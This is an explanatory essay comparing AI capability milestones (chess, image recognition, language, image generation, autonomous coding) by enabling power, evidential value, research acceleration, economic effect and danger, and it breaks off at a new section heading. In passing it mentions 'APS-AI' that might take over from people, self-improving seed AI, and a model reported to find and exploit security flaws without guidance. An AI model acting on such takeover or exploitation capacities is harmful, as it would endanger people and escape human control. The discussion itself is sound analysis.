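# Which AI capabilities mark the most consequential milestones in AI development

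## What a capability milestone is, and where the dispute began

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computer science that builds machines to do things that require intelligence in people, such as holding a conversation, recognising a face or proving a theorem. Histories of the field tend to present it as a series of firsts, and people disagree about which matter most. Some rank the use of language highest, while others choose interpreting images or generating images and video. Still others think the most important milestone will be the ability to do AI research, because a system that could do it could help to build its successors.

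The disagreement is older than the term "artificial intelligence". In 1948 the British mathematician Alan Turing, who had worked out the theory of the general-purpose computer twelve years earlier, wrote a report for the National Physical Laboratory called *Intelligent Machinery*. Turing listed five fields where a machine without a body should start, which were games such as chess, the learning of languages, translation, cryptography and mathematics. He thought learning languages would be the most impressive because it is the most human, but he doubted that it was feasible because it seemed to depend too much on sense organs and on moving about. Chess and cryptography need hardly any contact with the outside world.

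Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, returned to the question. The paper is best known for its imitation game, now usually called the "Turing test", in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. Turing chose typing to exclude looks and voice and leave only what he regarded as intellectual. His estimates implied that conversation needs far less storage than sight. The brain was then thought to store between 10^10 and 10^15 binary digits, and Turing guessed that most of that space held visual impressions. He thought playing the game well should take no more than about 10^9, "at any rate against a blind man", which is half of what he allowed for the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*.

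The 1950 paper also softens the doubt of 1948. Helen Keller, who lost her sight and hearing in infancy, was still educated, and Turing took this to show that eyes and legs are dispensable as long as teacher and pupil can communicate in both directions. On the last page, Turing asks which fields machines should start with. He writes that many people would favour a very abstract activity like chess. Another approach would be to buy the machine the best sense organs available and teach it to understand and speak English, pointing at things and naming them as one does with a child. Turing did not know which was right and recommended trying both.

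Turing's alternative to chess combined perception and language. For decades afterwards, researchers mostly worked on the two separately, and the language systems that eventually pulled ahead learned from text rather than from having things pointed out to them. That is one reason the present argument has more sides than Turing's had.

### Capability, benchmark and milestone

From here on, a *capability* means something an AI system can do at a stated level of performance and reliability. Without a stated level, "playing chess" is too vague to argue about, because it describes both a program that makes legal moves and one that beats the world champion.

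The reliability part of that definition changes the answer a great deal. In 2025 the best AI systems finished about half of the software tasks that take a skilled programmer a little over two hours. They reached an 80% success rate only on tasks that take the programmer about 25 minutes. Someone planning to leave such a system unsupervised would want to use the 25-minute figure, or one based on an even higher success rate.

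A *benchmark* is a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare systems. It might be a thousand photographs with known labels, scored by the percentage a system gets right. Without benchmarks, each developer would grade its work in its own way. But a score is only evidence of a capability. If the questions have leaked into the data from which a system learned, the score overstates its ability. Real tasks also tend to be messier than test tasks. In 2025, for example, a pop-up advertisement could derail a system navigating a website.

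A *milestone* is the point at which an AI system first reaches a stated capability, but it rarely has a single date. In chess, Deep Blue, a supercomputer IBM built for the game, won a game against the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in February 1996 but lost the match. Most histories give the date as May 1997, when it won the rematch by a single point, though one close match is weak evidence of reliable superiority. There was little doubt that machines were better by 2005, after Hydra, another machine with special hardware, took five and a half points out of six from Michael Adams, one of the strongest players in the world. Chess at that level became affordable in 2006, when Deep Fritz, a commercial program running on a personal computer, beat the reigning champion, Vladimir Kramnik. By about 2009, a mobile phone could play at grandmaster level.

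Thirteen years passed between the first demonstration and wide use, with reliable performance and affordable use in between. A researcher who wants to know what is possible will care most about 1996 or 1997. The phone matters far more to a chess teacher or someone worried about cheating at tournaments. Two people can agree on every fact and still disagree about which date was the consequential one, because they mean different things by "consequential."

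### How the systems work

Turing had a practical reason for wanting machines that learn. Sixty people programming at Turing's own rate of a thousand digits a day would need fifty years to write the billion or so digits that the imitation game might require, even if they discarded nothing. Turing proposed instead to program something like a child's mind and then educate it, partly through rewards and punishments. Present-day AI follows that plan in spirit, though the "child" is a neural network and its training is very different from schooling.

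A neural network is a large amount of simple arithmetic arranged in layers. Numbers go in, such as the brightness of pixels or codes for words. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers, the *weights*, adds up the results and passes the total on, usually after some small change such as replacing a negative total with zero. At first the weights are random and the output is rubbish. *Training* fixes this by example. A program feeds in an input for which it has the right answer and measures the error as a single number, the loss L. It then works out, for every weight w, how fast L would change if w rose slightly, a quantity mathematicians write as ∂L/∂w, and it shifts each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

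new w = old w − η × ∂L/∂w

Here η is a small number that sets the size of the step. After enough repetitions over millions or billions of examples, the weights settle at values that also work for inputs outside the training data.

Nobody writes down the skill a system gains through training. Turing expected this, and wrote that the teacher of a learning machine would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside". Developers therefore find out what a trained system can do largely by testing it, which is why much of the argument about milestones is about benchmarks.

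A *language model* is a neural network that has learned to predict text. A program splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the network assigns a probability to each possible next token. After "she put the kettle on and made a pot of", a decent model gives "tea" a high probability. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the token that actually followed, so it is about 0.2 if that probability was 80% and 4.6 if it was 1%. Learning grammar, facts about the world and how arguments usually run improves prediction and so lowers the loss. To produce text, the program picks a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the end and repeats the process. Developers usually train the model further so that it answers questions instead of just predicting web pages, using examples of instructions and good responses, and rewards for answers that people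 prefer or that a program can check. Many recent models also write out intermediate steps before they answer, which takes more computing and helps most with mathematics and programming.

An image classifier turns pixels into a label. A small colour picture, 224 pixels on each side, comes to 150,528 numbers, three for each pixel. In one long-standing design, the early layers slide small grids of weights across the picture and respond strongly wherever the pixels match the weights, typically at an edge or a patch of colour. Later layers respond to combinations of those responses, such as a texture, then an eye or a wheel. The last layer gives one score for each possible label. To turn the scores into probabilities, the program raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total. The network trains on pictures that people have labelled, and the loss is again the negative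 logarithm of the probability on the right label. The label "dog" doesn't include where the dog is or how it is moving, so classification is only a narrow part of *visual perception*, which covers extracting objects, positions, motion and meaning from images or video.

*Image generation* produces new images from a description or another input. Many different pictures fit "a red boat in fog", so the task is hard to set as an exercise with one right answer. Diffusion, the method behind many image generators, instead trains a network to remove noise, which does have a right answer. The training program mixes a picture x with random noise ε to get a·x + b·ε, where the share of noise varies from slight to nearly total. The network receives the mixture and the picture's caption and estimates the noise, and the loss is the squared difference between its estimate and the real ε. To make a new picture,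 the program starts from pure noise, has the network estimate the noise in it, removes some of that noise and repeats, often dozens of times, with the caption guiding every step. The resulting boat need not match any photograph in the training data. Other generators build a picture piece by piece, much as a language model builds a sentence. *Video generation* produces moving pictures, and it also has to keep the boat looking like the same boat from one frame to the next.

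All these networks turn their inputs into lists of numbers, so developers can join them. A *multimodal model* handles more than one kind of data, such as text and images. Usually, a program cuts the picture into small squares and passes them through a separate vision network, the encoder. Another step converts the encoder's output into lists of the same length as those that represent text tokens. The language model then processes the picture and the question about it as a single sequence. Training on pictures paired with text teaches the system to relate the two. Some newer designs have no separate encoder. *Introducing Gemma 4 12B* (Lacombe and Martins, 2026) describes a Google model for laptops as "unified" and "encoder-free", meaning that the main network handles the image itself.

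Developers have begun to merge outputs as well. Google DeepMind's product page *Gemini Omni* describes a model that combines reasoning with creating things from any kind of input, "starting with video". The merger is not complete, since Google DeepMind still lists separate models for detailed images, cinematic video, interactive worlds and robots. But it already makes capabilities harder to rank, because when a single network reads a question, examines a photograph and draws the answer, it is hard to know how much of the result to credit to language and how much to vision. The approach is much like Turing's proposal to combine sense organs with English, except that developers mostly began with English and added sight later.

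### Leading systems in December 2026

The strongest systems now do work that would recently have counted as a milestone in several of these fields at once. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the American developer's new model, offered in two versions with different safeguards, made substantial progress on robotics tests, settled two unsolved questions about black holes and produced its own designs for three electronic devices, all of which worked. It also took 30 hours to put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check. The most visible progress has been in mathematics, the last of the five fields Turing listed in 1948. On November 20 the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed (Yates, *AI may have helped solve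 the most famous problem in maths*, 2026). The proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which software can check every logical step. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that independent mathematicians ran several such checkers over it the next day and found every step valid. News coverage differs on who achieved the milestone. The headline of Euronews' *AI just cracked the biggest maths problem of all time* (2026) credits the AI and Williams's credits the mathematician, while Alpöge himself, quoted by Yates, used the phrase "working with Claude".

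## What "consequential" can mean

Forecasters have many names for the decisive milestone in AI, reflecting different ideas of what makes it decisive. AISafety.info, a website that explains AI risk to newcomers, collects a dozen of these names. "Artificial general intelligence" (AGI) is defined by breadth, as AI that matches people across most or all cognitive tasks. "Transformative AI" is defined by its effect on society, which in one version must be at least as large as that of the Industrial Revolution. "Seed AI" is defined by its ability to do research, specifically to program its own successors. "APS-AI" combines power, planning and strategic awareness, which might let it take over from people. A system could reach one of these milestones without reaching the others.

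Most arguments about which capabilities matter come down to five criteria.

### Five criteria

*Enabling power* is how many other capabilities become reachable once AI systems have a given one. The strict version is a "but for" test, which *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025) uses to identify "precursory capabilities", without which a more advanced capability is impossible. A capability scores high if developers tried to reach several others without it and failed, then succeeded soon after it arrived. Such clear evidence is rare. The count also depends on how finely one divides capabilities, since translation could be one capability or thousands, one for each pair of languages. Anyone mapping which capabilities depend on which has to decide how to divide them first.

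*Evidential value* is how much reaching the milestone should change an estimate of how near general intelligence is. Probability theory gives this an exact form:

odds afterwards = odds before × P(milestone, if AGI is near) / P(milestone, if AGI is far off)

Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that AGI is near, or odds of 1 to 4. If the milestone had a 90% chance of happening by now with AGI near and a 30% chance with AGI far off, seeing it happen triples the odds to 3 to 4, or 43%. If the two chances were 90% and 85%, the estimate would rise only to 21%. So a capability scores high when there is good reason to think it would be unlikely unless general intelligence were close. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research reasoned similarly from the length of task that AI systems could complete. If that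 length kept doubling every 170 days, systems would handle month-long tasks with 80% reliability in about four years, and AI research might then speed up substantially. The researcher was not very confident about extrapolating that far.

*Acceleration of AI research* is how much faster AI advances because AI systems do part of the work. It can be measured as the time a fixed amount of progress used to take, divided by the time it takes now. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy for deciding when a model needs extra safeguards, gives two signs of fully automated research. One is a generation's worth of improvement in about four weeks, a fifth of the time it took in 2024, with that pace lasting for several months.

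High scores on programming benchmarks are much weaker evidence. If writing code takes up 40% of a research project and AI makes it instantaneous, the project still takes 60% as long as before, a speed-up of about 1.7 times. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) treats benchmarks as a leading indicator and proposes also tracking how much less computing it takes each year to reach a fixed score, how researchers at the laboratories spend their time, how many researchers the companies employ, and how much of the research budget goes to computing. It also notes that AI generates half of the new code at Google. That is good evidence of wide use, but it doesn't establish that Google's models are improving any faster.

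*Economic effect* is the change in output, prices and jobs once people use the capability. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), an expert survey, defines "transformative" AI as AI that replaces people in at least half of economically useful work. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) defines a lower level, "narrowly transformative" AI, which could bring practically irreversible change to a single sector such as education or warfare. Evidence of a large economic effect has to come from outside the laboratory and tends to arrive late. In *AGI is not a milestone*, a 2025 essay, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue that even very capable AI will take decades to change the economy, because companies first have to develop products, train staff and reorganise, as they did with electricity. AI might spread faster than electricity did, but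 the essay is right that testing a model on its own cannot measure its economic effect.

*Danger* is how much harm the capability makes possible. OpenAI defines "severe harm" as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. It most closely tracks capabilities that evaluators can measure and that could plausibly lead to harm on that scale. The harm must also be impossible with older tools, such as those of 2021, and either immediate or beyond remedy. The best evidence of danger is a test in which the system does something that used to require rare experts. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, 2026, names Astra as the company's first model at the "Critical" level in cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person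 guiding each step.

These tests leave out slow harms, such as the gradual spread of surveillance, so a capability that fails them may still do damage. Kapoor and Narayanan add that danger depends on power as well as capability, with power meaning what people allow a system to do. The same model is riskier with access to a bank's passwords than in a chat window. They also argue that people can keep AI under control however capable it becomes, a much more contentious claim.

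The criteria overlap. OpenAI lists self-improvement as one of the three dangers it tracks, alongside cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, because new risks might appear faster than people could deal with them. But a capability can also meet one criterion and not another. For example, one that changes millions of jobs may be weak evidence about AGI.

### Causes, indicators and methods

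A milestone can cause later progress or merely indicate that progress is under way. We can distinguish the two by asking what would have happened without it. *The Significance Persistence Contingency Framework* (MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder, 2022) uses this test to assess the importance of historical events. If Kasparov had won the 1997 rematch against Deep Blue, another machine would probably have beaten a world champion within a few years, and it is hard to think of a language model that would have arrived later. Deep Blue's victory indicated that computers had become very fast, but it caused little beyond chess, except perhaps by attracting money and students to the field.

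A capability needs only to be an indicator to have evidential value, but it must be a cause to meet any of the other four criteria. People often claim causation when they have only shown that two capabilities arrived together. A single large training run can produce both, making each a good sign of the other even though neither made the other possible. The distinction matters to anyone who wants to slow AI down or speed it up, because holding back one capability delays others only if they depend on it. A ban on chess programs in 1996, for example, would have delayed chess programs but not other AI capabilities.

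It can also be unclear whether the capability or the method behind it mattered. From 2010 to 2017, researchers competed in the ImageNet contest to write programs that could identify what was in a photograph. A neural network called AlexNet won in 2012. That win may have been important because it showed that a computer could recognise objects, or because it proved that large neural networks work. If the proof had come from speech recognition instead, much of what followed might have happened anyway, which suggests that the method mattered more. Deep Blue's method, which combined a search through possible moves with rules for judging positions, had far less to offer outside games. Eckersley and Nasser (2017) compiled *Measuring the Progress of AI Research*, a catalogue of results, for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. They wanted each measure to state both what the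 software learns to do and what data it learns from, because the data is sometimes the interesting part.

### What makes a milestone usable

Having a criterion in mind doesn't guarantee a good test of it. *Toward Better AI Milestones*, a 2023 blog essay, gives four requirements for a milestone. It should be defined clearly enough to evaluate easily, and it should indicate real impact on the economy and society. It should also measure the thing of interest directly, not through an easier substitute, and rule out degenerate solutions, which satisfy the wording but miss the point.

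"The first published book by an AI" fails the last requirement. A program called Racter reached this milestone in 1984 with *The Policeman's Beard Is Half Constructed*, a collection of near-nonsense that was probably published only because a computer had written it.

The essay's main example of a bad proxy is the bar exam, which American lawyers must pass before they can practise. The exam works fairly well for people because someone who can answer hundreds of legal questions can usually also remember what a client said last month, follow a long argument and refrain from inventing cases. Examiners therefore don't need to test those abilities separately. A language model can lack them and still pass, as GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, did. It had no lasting memory, reasoned unreliably at length and made things up. The essay attributes the pass to memorising a vast library of text. Even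 if that is only part of the explanation, the score was genuine, and the mistake was to infer from it that the model could practise law.

Chess had failed as a proxy for reasoning in the same way. With driverless cars, by contrast, progress on real roads kept falling short of predictions, while progress on exams and games kept beating them. The essay therefore recommends measuring AI on real tasks with economic value, but scores on these can fall even when the AI is no worse. Suppose an open-source software project has 1,000 open requests for improvements and AI can deal with 600 of them, a score of 60%. Once it has dealt with those, only the 400 it can't handle remain, and its score is zero. Jobs change in the same way when AI takes over parts of them.

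The first two requirements are also hard to satisfy together. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that the first atomic bomb was a real milestone because nobody could miss the explosion and its effects were immediate. Few AI capabilities meet both conditions. A benchmark gives a clear result as soon as it is run, whereas economic evidence may take years to appear and is rarely as clear.

*Toward Better AI Milestones* finds that only two of its proposals seem to meet every requirement: acing the Putnam, a mathematics competition for university students, and doing the laundry in a house the robot has never seen. The Putnam is an odd choice, since a competition is a proxy for mathematics much as the bar exam is for law. Another of its proposals, new theorems from a general-purpose system that experts value on their merits, looks better now. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge announced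 in November 2026 after working with Claude fits it well, but the proof's economic impact is unclear and, because a mathematician took part, it doesn't show what the model could have done alone.

### Five milestones compared

The table applies the five criteria to five capabilities, each defined here by a level of performance. Champion chess means beating the world champion, and image recognition means naming the main object in a photograph about as accurately as a person. Few-shot language use means doing a new task from a handful of examples in the prompt, as OpenAI's GPT-3 did in 2020. Text-to-image generation means producing a convincing picture for most descriptions. Autonomous coding means finishing, without supervision, software tasks that would take a skilled programmer about a day. The ratings are rough judgements made with hindsight, and they apply to the capability, not the method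 behind it.

| Milestone | Enabling power | Evidential value | Acceleration of AI research | Economic effect | Danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Champion chess | Low: few other tasks need it | Low: search was enough, without general reasoning | Low: researchers have little use for it | Low: the market is small | Low: there is no clear path to severe harm |
| Image recognition | Medium: robots and driverless cars build on it | Low: naming objects takes little reasoning | Low: few research tasks depend on it | Medium: it sorts photographs, inspects goods and helps to read scans | Medium: it can help to aim weapons and track people |
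| Few-shot language use | High: one model can attempt a vast range of tasks | High: it works on tasks outside the model's specific training | Medium: it helps with reading, drafting and short programs | Medium: it touches most office work, but people must check the results | Low: it makes spam and propaganda cheaper but gives little expert help |
| Text-to-image generation | Low: few other skills need it | Low: a good picture takes little planning | Low: it supplies some training data | Medium: it changes illustration and advertising | Low: forgery and abuse are serious but mostly fall below OpenAI's bar |
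| Autonomous coding | Medium: it can build tools for other tasks, but few strictly require it | High: long tasks take planning and recovery from mistakes | High: much of AI research is programming | High: nearly every industry uses software | High: the same skills can find and exploit security flaws |

The ranking changes from column to column. Few-shot language use ranks first for enabling power but below autonomous coding for acceleration and economic effect. For danger, it ranks below both autonomous coding and image recognition. Text-to-image generation ranks near the bottom by most criteria but ties with language use and image recognition for economic effect.

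Some of these ratings have better support than others. Autonomous coding was still a distant prospect in 2017, when Eckersley and Nasser called writing programs from a description "presently a very unsolved problem". Some expert opinion supports its high rating on acceleration. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in the summer of 2025, and 17 described a path from better coding to automated research. One thought a model that is really good at coding is "almost already very good at ML R&D" (machine learning research and development). The interviewers had invited 182 people and recruited partly among those who had written about self-improving AI, so the sample probably leans towards people who take the idea seriously. The support for the danger rating comes from Free Press Journal's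 *OpenAI's Upcoming Astra AI Shows Major Cybersecurity Breakthroughs* (2026), which reported that Astra made major advances in coding and cybersecurity at the same time.

The least secure rating may be the low evidential value of text-to-image generation. Anyone who thinks that drawing a convincing scene requires understanding how the physical world works would raise it. If methods counted as well as capabilities, image recognition would rise to "high" for enabling power, because researchers went on to use large neural networks for almost everything else, but the rating for chess would not change.

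### Is every ranking arbitrary?

The order depends on the criterion, but choosing a criterion can't produce just any ranking. Champion chess doesn't beat any other row in any column, so no way of weighting the criteria could put it first. Autonomous coding equals or beats everything except language in every column. On these ratings, the top place therefore always goes to coding or language, and the choice of criterion decides between them. A composite score would still involve that choice, because somebody has to set the weights.

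The purpose of a ranking can determine which meaning of "consequential" to use. The philosopher Guy Kahane argues in *Importance, Value, and Causal Impact* that importance is always relative to a domain, so a slip of the tongue can matter enormously to a career and not at all to a country. In the same way, a security agency has good reason to rank capabilities by danger, an investor by economic effect, and someone forecasting AGI by their value as evidence. Their lists can differ without contradicting one another. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND that language models mostly drafted and staff checked, makes a similar point about forecasts. A government official and a venture capitalist can accept the same forecast and reach different conclusions because they weigh security against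 innovation differently.

The reply works only if people state the purpose before they see the ranking. It also doesn't make every purpose equally good. Kahane notes that something can be important for counting blades of grass, but that gives people a reason to care about it only if they want to count grass. Preventing thousands of deaths is a better purpose for a ranking.

Importance also depends on what something is compared with. In Kahane's example, the playwright Ben Jonson would have been a far more important figure if Shakespeare had died very young, even with Jonson's own influence unchanged. Similarly, when a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, few other AI achievements rivaled it in importance.

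## Ranking capabilities by what they make possible

Ranking capabilities by enabling power, or how many others each one makes reachable, requires knowing which capabilities depend on which. In 2015 nobody had worked out these dependencies in detail. In *Modeling Progress in AI*, Brundage (2015) knew of no detailed roadmap for AI, though robotics had several. He also complained that people who argued about the pace of AI rarely stated their theories precisely enough to test.

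Brundage suggested borrowing from research on human intelligence, where some models assume that mental abilities improve one another. In AI the links could also be negative, because combining two abilities in one system can make each worse. Having one program that is good at language and another that is good at perception is not the same as having a machine that can do a customer service job requiring both.

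A year later the Czech company GoodAI set out its own roadmap. *A Framework for Searching for General Artificial Intelligence* (Rosa and Feyereisl, 2016) describes it as a partially ordered list of skills, in which some skills must come before others and the rest can come in any order. The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget's work on the stages of children's thinking inspired the order. The AI would start with a few built-in skills and learn simple general ones from a teacher, including a simple language, before moving on to complex reasoning and specialised skills. Rosa and Feyereisl ruled out skipping ahead, because each skill was supposed to reuse earlier ones. By that standard even chess was still an open problem, since chess programs hadn't built their skill on anything simpler.

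### From interviews to a map

*Artificial Canaries* (Cremer and Whittlestone, 2021) proposes a way to identify the capabilities that matter most. It calls these milestones "canaries", after the birds that warned coal miners of bad air. Its premise is that capabilities come in sequence, so a few of them make many others possible. The paper gives two examples: a musical "protolanguage" may have prepared early humans for grammar, and better ways of training neural networks allowed fast progress on image recognition, translation and speech recognition. The second example is a method rather than a capability, so it gives less support for ranking capabilities than it seems to.

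The procedure has three steps. First, the organisers choose an event they want to anticipate, such as the arrival of human-level AI. Next, they ask experts from many fields what stands in its way, keeping each expert to their own field. A machine learning researcher describes the limits of the methods they use every day, and a psychologist names human abilities that machines lack. Finally, the organisers turn each limitation into a milestone. If today's systems can't keep learning after training, the milestone is a system that can.

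Next, the experts draw arrows between the milestones. An arrow from A to B means at least that progress on A allows further progress on B. A group can choose a stricter meaning, that B is impossible without A. The experts might each draw a map and then merge them through discussion, or build one together and vote when they can't agree.

In the last step, the experts look for milestones with many outgoing arrows to other things the event requires, and for bottlenecks, which are milestones that provide the only way to reach something the event requires.

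Cremer and Whittlestone tried this on human-level AI, which they defined as matching an average adult on the key cognitive measures that economically relevant tasks require. Cremer had already interviewed 25 experts, including computer scientists, cognitive scientists and neuroscientists, about what kept machine learning from getting there. The two authors turned the answers into milestones, but they drew the arrows themselves. The trial therefore left out the debate among experts that is meant to catch individual mistakes, and they call their map "far from definitive". It gave them three candidates:

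- **Representations that allow variable-binding.** The system keeps the parts of a situation separate and can recombine them, so that if it understands "the dog chased the cat" it also understands the reverse. Cremer and Whittlestone guessed that grammar, mathematical reasoning, concept formation and flexible memory all rest on this.
- **Flexible memory.** The system stores knowledge, recognises when it applies and reuses it. This would let it learn continually and correct old interpretations when new information arrives.
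- **Positing unobservables.** The system uses concepts that are not visible in a scene, such as number or intention. On the map this ability depends on handling abstract concepts, and reasoning about causes depends on it in turn.

Language, vision and image generation as such are not among the three abilities. Grammar is on the map, but as something that variable-binding makes possible. Anyone who defends language on the grounds that all three abilities are part of using it well would in effect concede that those abilities matter more than language as a whole.

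The result also depends on which event is being considered. Cremer and Whittlestone sketch a second case, in which automated social media accounts manipulate elections. Here they do treat language as the bottleneck, because people stop replying once they realise they are talking to a bot. Their example of a canary is sentiment analysis, working out the feelings expressed in a text, which would be an unlikely choice for the most important step towards human-level AI.

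### How one arrow can change the answer

Cremer and Whittlestone count only arrows to things the event requires, because other arrows contribute nothing to it. Suppose capability A leads to C, D and E, only B leads to F, and the event requires F but not C, D or E. B is then the bottleneck, although a simple count of outgoing arrows would rank A first, with three to B's one.

Now suppose someone discovers that D also leads to F. Developers can then reach F either from B or by going from A to D to F. B is no longer a bottleneck, even though B itself hasn't changed.

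That conclusion depends on reading each arrow as one possible route. If an arrow instead marks a requirement, the new arrow means F needs both B and D. Since D needs A, there are now three bottlenecks.

| Map | Bottlenecks for F if arrows are possible routes | Bottlenecks for F if arrows are requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Original | B | B |
| With an arrow from D to F | None | A, B and D |

Overlooking one arrow changes an arrow count by only one, but it can make a capability look like a bottleneck when it isn't one. Splitting capabilities more finely mainly distorts the counts. If C is split into four capabilities, A's count rises from three to six, but F still depends on B as before.

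Overlooking other routes to a result can make a capability seem more necessary than it is. Deep Blue reached champion-level chess through search, though playing that well had once seemed to require something like general reasoning. Calling language or vision a bottleneck now requires showing that no other route exists, which is much harder than showing that the route through language or vision works.

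### Etzioni's warning signs

The computer scientist Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI, also wrote about canaries in February 2020, but used the word differently. He thought fears of superintelligence were premature and named four signs that would change that: systems that formulate their own learning problems, human-level driving, AI doctors and substantive conversation. He dismissed wins at games such as Go because people had done most of the work of framing the problem, and the Turing test because a machine that passed it would already have reached human level. The forum post *Response to Oren Etzioni* reproduces his whole article with a critic's objections inserted.

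Driving is on this list of indicators because it is hard. No other capability depends on it, so a map of dependencies could leave it out.

The first sign, conversation, has clearly appeared. Etzioni had told Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, that a trophy didn't fit into a carry-on because it was too large, and asked what to do. Alexa had no answer. According to Etzioni, it couldn't reason about size and so couldn't tell whether "it" meant the trophy or the bag. *Response to Oren Etzioni* pointed out that GPT-2, a 2019 language model from OpenAI, had already raised the best score on a test of such sentences from 63% to 71%, against about 92% for people. By the end of 2022, ChatGPT could discuss almost any subject at length, and current models are much better.

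Two of the others have appeared in part. Etzioni wrote that people identify, frame and shape learning problems, and that machines couldn't come close to doing this. AI systems now do some of it when they carry out AI research, though people usually still choose the aim. A chatbot can also interview a patient in writing and discuss possible complications, but Etzioni's standard was a system that could handle most of a doctor's work, including the unexpected, and people still do most of that work.

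Driving has the best-documented record. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, gave 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, or about 357,000 a week. Hubbard's *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (2026) reports these figures from the state regulator. Waymo says it gives more than half a million rides a week across all its cities. Its cars are also safer than human drivers by the usual measure, crashes per million miles. An independent study by an insurance industry institute found a rate of 1.28 for Waymo and 4.06 for people, which is 68% lower for Waymo, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). The reduction was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026).

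Then, on November 5, three Waymo cars drove into a construction closure on a freeway near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. In a separate incident, a Waymo tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. On November 11 California barred the company's driverless cars from freeways, and Waymo suspended driverless freeway rides nationwide, as it had after similar incidents in May. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports these events and quotes the company as saying that the recent incidents caused no injuries or collisions. Waymo later recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). One recall concerned closed freeway lanes, and the other, cars that didn't stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand.

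Etzioni was willing to allow limited self-driving cars as soon as they reduced accidents, but would count this canary as dead only when cars drove at a human level. He saw atypical situations as the main obstacle. Waymo has met the first standard but not quite the second. Its cars can still misread a row of cones or a police officer's raised hand, which most drivers understand, and remote staff help them when they run into trouble. Brundage warned in 2015 that a system might beat people in almost every case and still be unattractive to companies because it failed catastrophically in the rest, in ways people never would.

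### Do capabilities have to come in order?

Machines have acquired abilities in an order that would be odd for a child. They played champion-level chess fifteen years before AlexNet succeeded at recognising everyday objects. Rosa and Feyereisl at GoodAI wanted their AI to learn simple language and how the world works before specific facts, such as the capital of the Czech Republic. Language models learned that fact and grammar in the same training, from the same kind of text. Machines therefore don't have to learn in a set order, though a good curriculum might still help them learn faster, which was GoodAI's main concern.

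Cremer and Whittlestone rely less on human development, but they recommend consulting developmental psychologists and experts on animals about the order in which abilities emerge. This is useful only if abilities depend on one another in the same way in machines. The order in children may depend heavily on muscles, brain growth and what parents choose to teach, none of which constrains a neural network.

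A more serious problem for their map is that language models gained many of the listed abilities together. In 2020, some months before the map came out, GPT-3 could write grammatical English, translate and do simple arithmetic. It could also write about people's intentions, one of the "unobservables", though it had learned only from text and had never processed a visual scene. Most of these abilities improved at once as developers trained larger models on more data, and nobody had to achieve variable-binding separately before starting on grammar.

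A defender of the map could say that the networks did learn variable-binding somewhere in their weights, and that the other abilities followed. That may well be true, but if so, nobody noticed the crucial milestone when it happened, and it provided no early warning.

Flexible memory is a better candidate. GPT-4 passed the bar exam without it, but a system that has to learn a job over several months, as a new employee does, may need it.

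The simultaneous gains suggest a different map, in which arrows lead from larger training runs to most of the capabilities. A training run combines resources and methods, so it can't appear on a map of capabilities alone. Brundage wanted models of progress to include computer hardware explicitly, and cited an analysis which found that better algorithms had contributed 50% to 100% as much improvement as better hardware in several areas of computing.

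Cremer and Whittlestone expected some of these problems. They wrote that any such map would be very uncertain, especially for a goal as vague as human-level AI, and suggested marking the doubtful parts. They also expected to revise the map, since a poorly understood milestone may turn out to be several smaller ones, and new arrows could turn an ordinary milestone into a canary. Consulting a varied group of experts should reduce errors, because links that people from different fields agree on are more likely to be real. They acknowledged that one capability might follow another so quickly that governments would have little time to react, and that a good map could help developers speed up.

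Cremer and Whittlestone defend their method mainly by arguing that the alternative is worse. Researchers already rely on unstated maps when they choose what to work on, and without a shared one, governments would either not prepare at all or rely on individual scholars' guesses. Cremer and Whittlestone expect those guesses to be wrong more often, though they accept that the method's accuracy can only be learned by trying it and tracking its predictions. They would also rather monitor a few capabilities that turn out not to matter than miss one that does, so they favour a low threshold for calling something a canary. That is sensible advice for a government deciding what to watch, but it helps less with ranking capabilities, because a low threshold produces a long list of canaries and no way of choosing between them.

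## Milestones as evidence that general intelligence is near

Cremer and Whittlestone chose their canaries because other capabilities seemed to depend on them. People often use milestones more directly, as proof that a machine already has general intelligence. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Task T requires general intelligence.
2. A system does T.
3. So the system has general intelligence.

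The conclusion follows if both premises are true. Researchers can usually check premise 2 by testing the system, so most of the dispute is about premise 1. People have used chess, vision, translation, conversation and mathematical research as T, usually with a plausible reason to think that no narrower machine could do the task.

### AI-complete tasks

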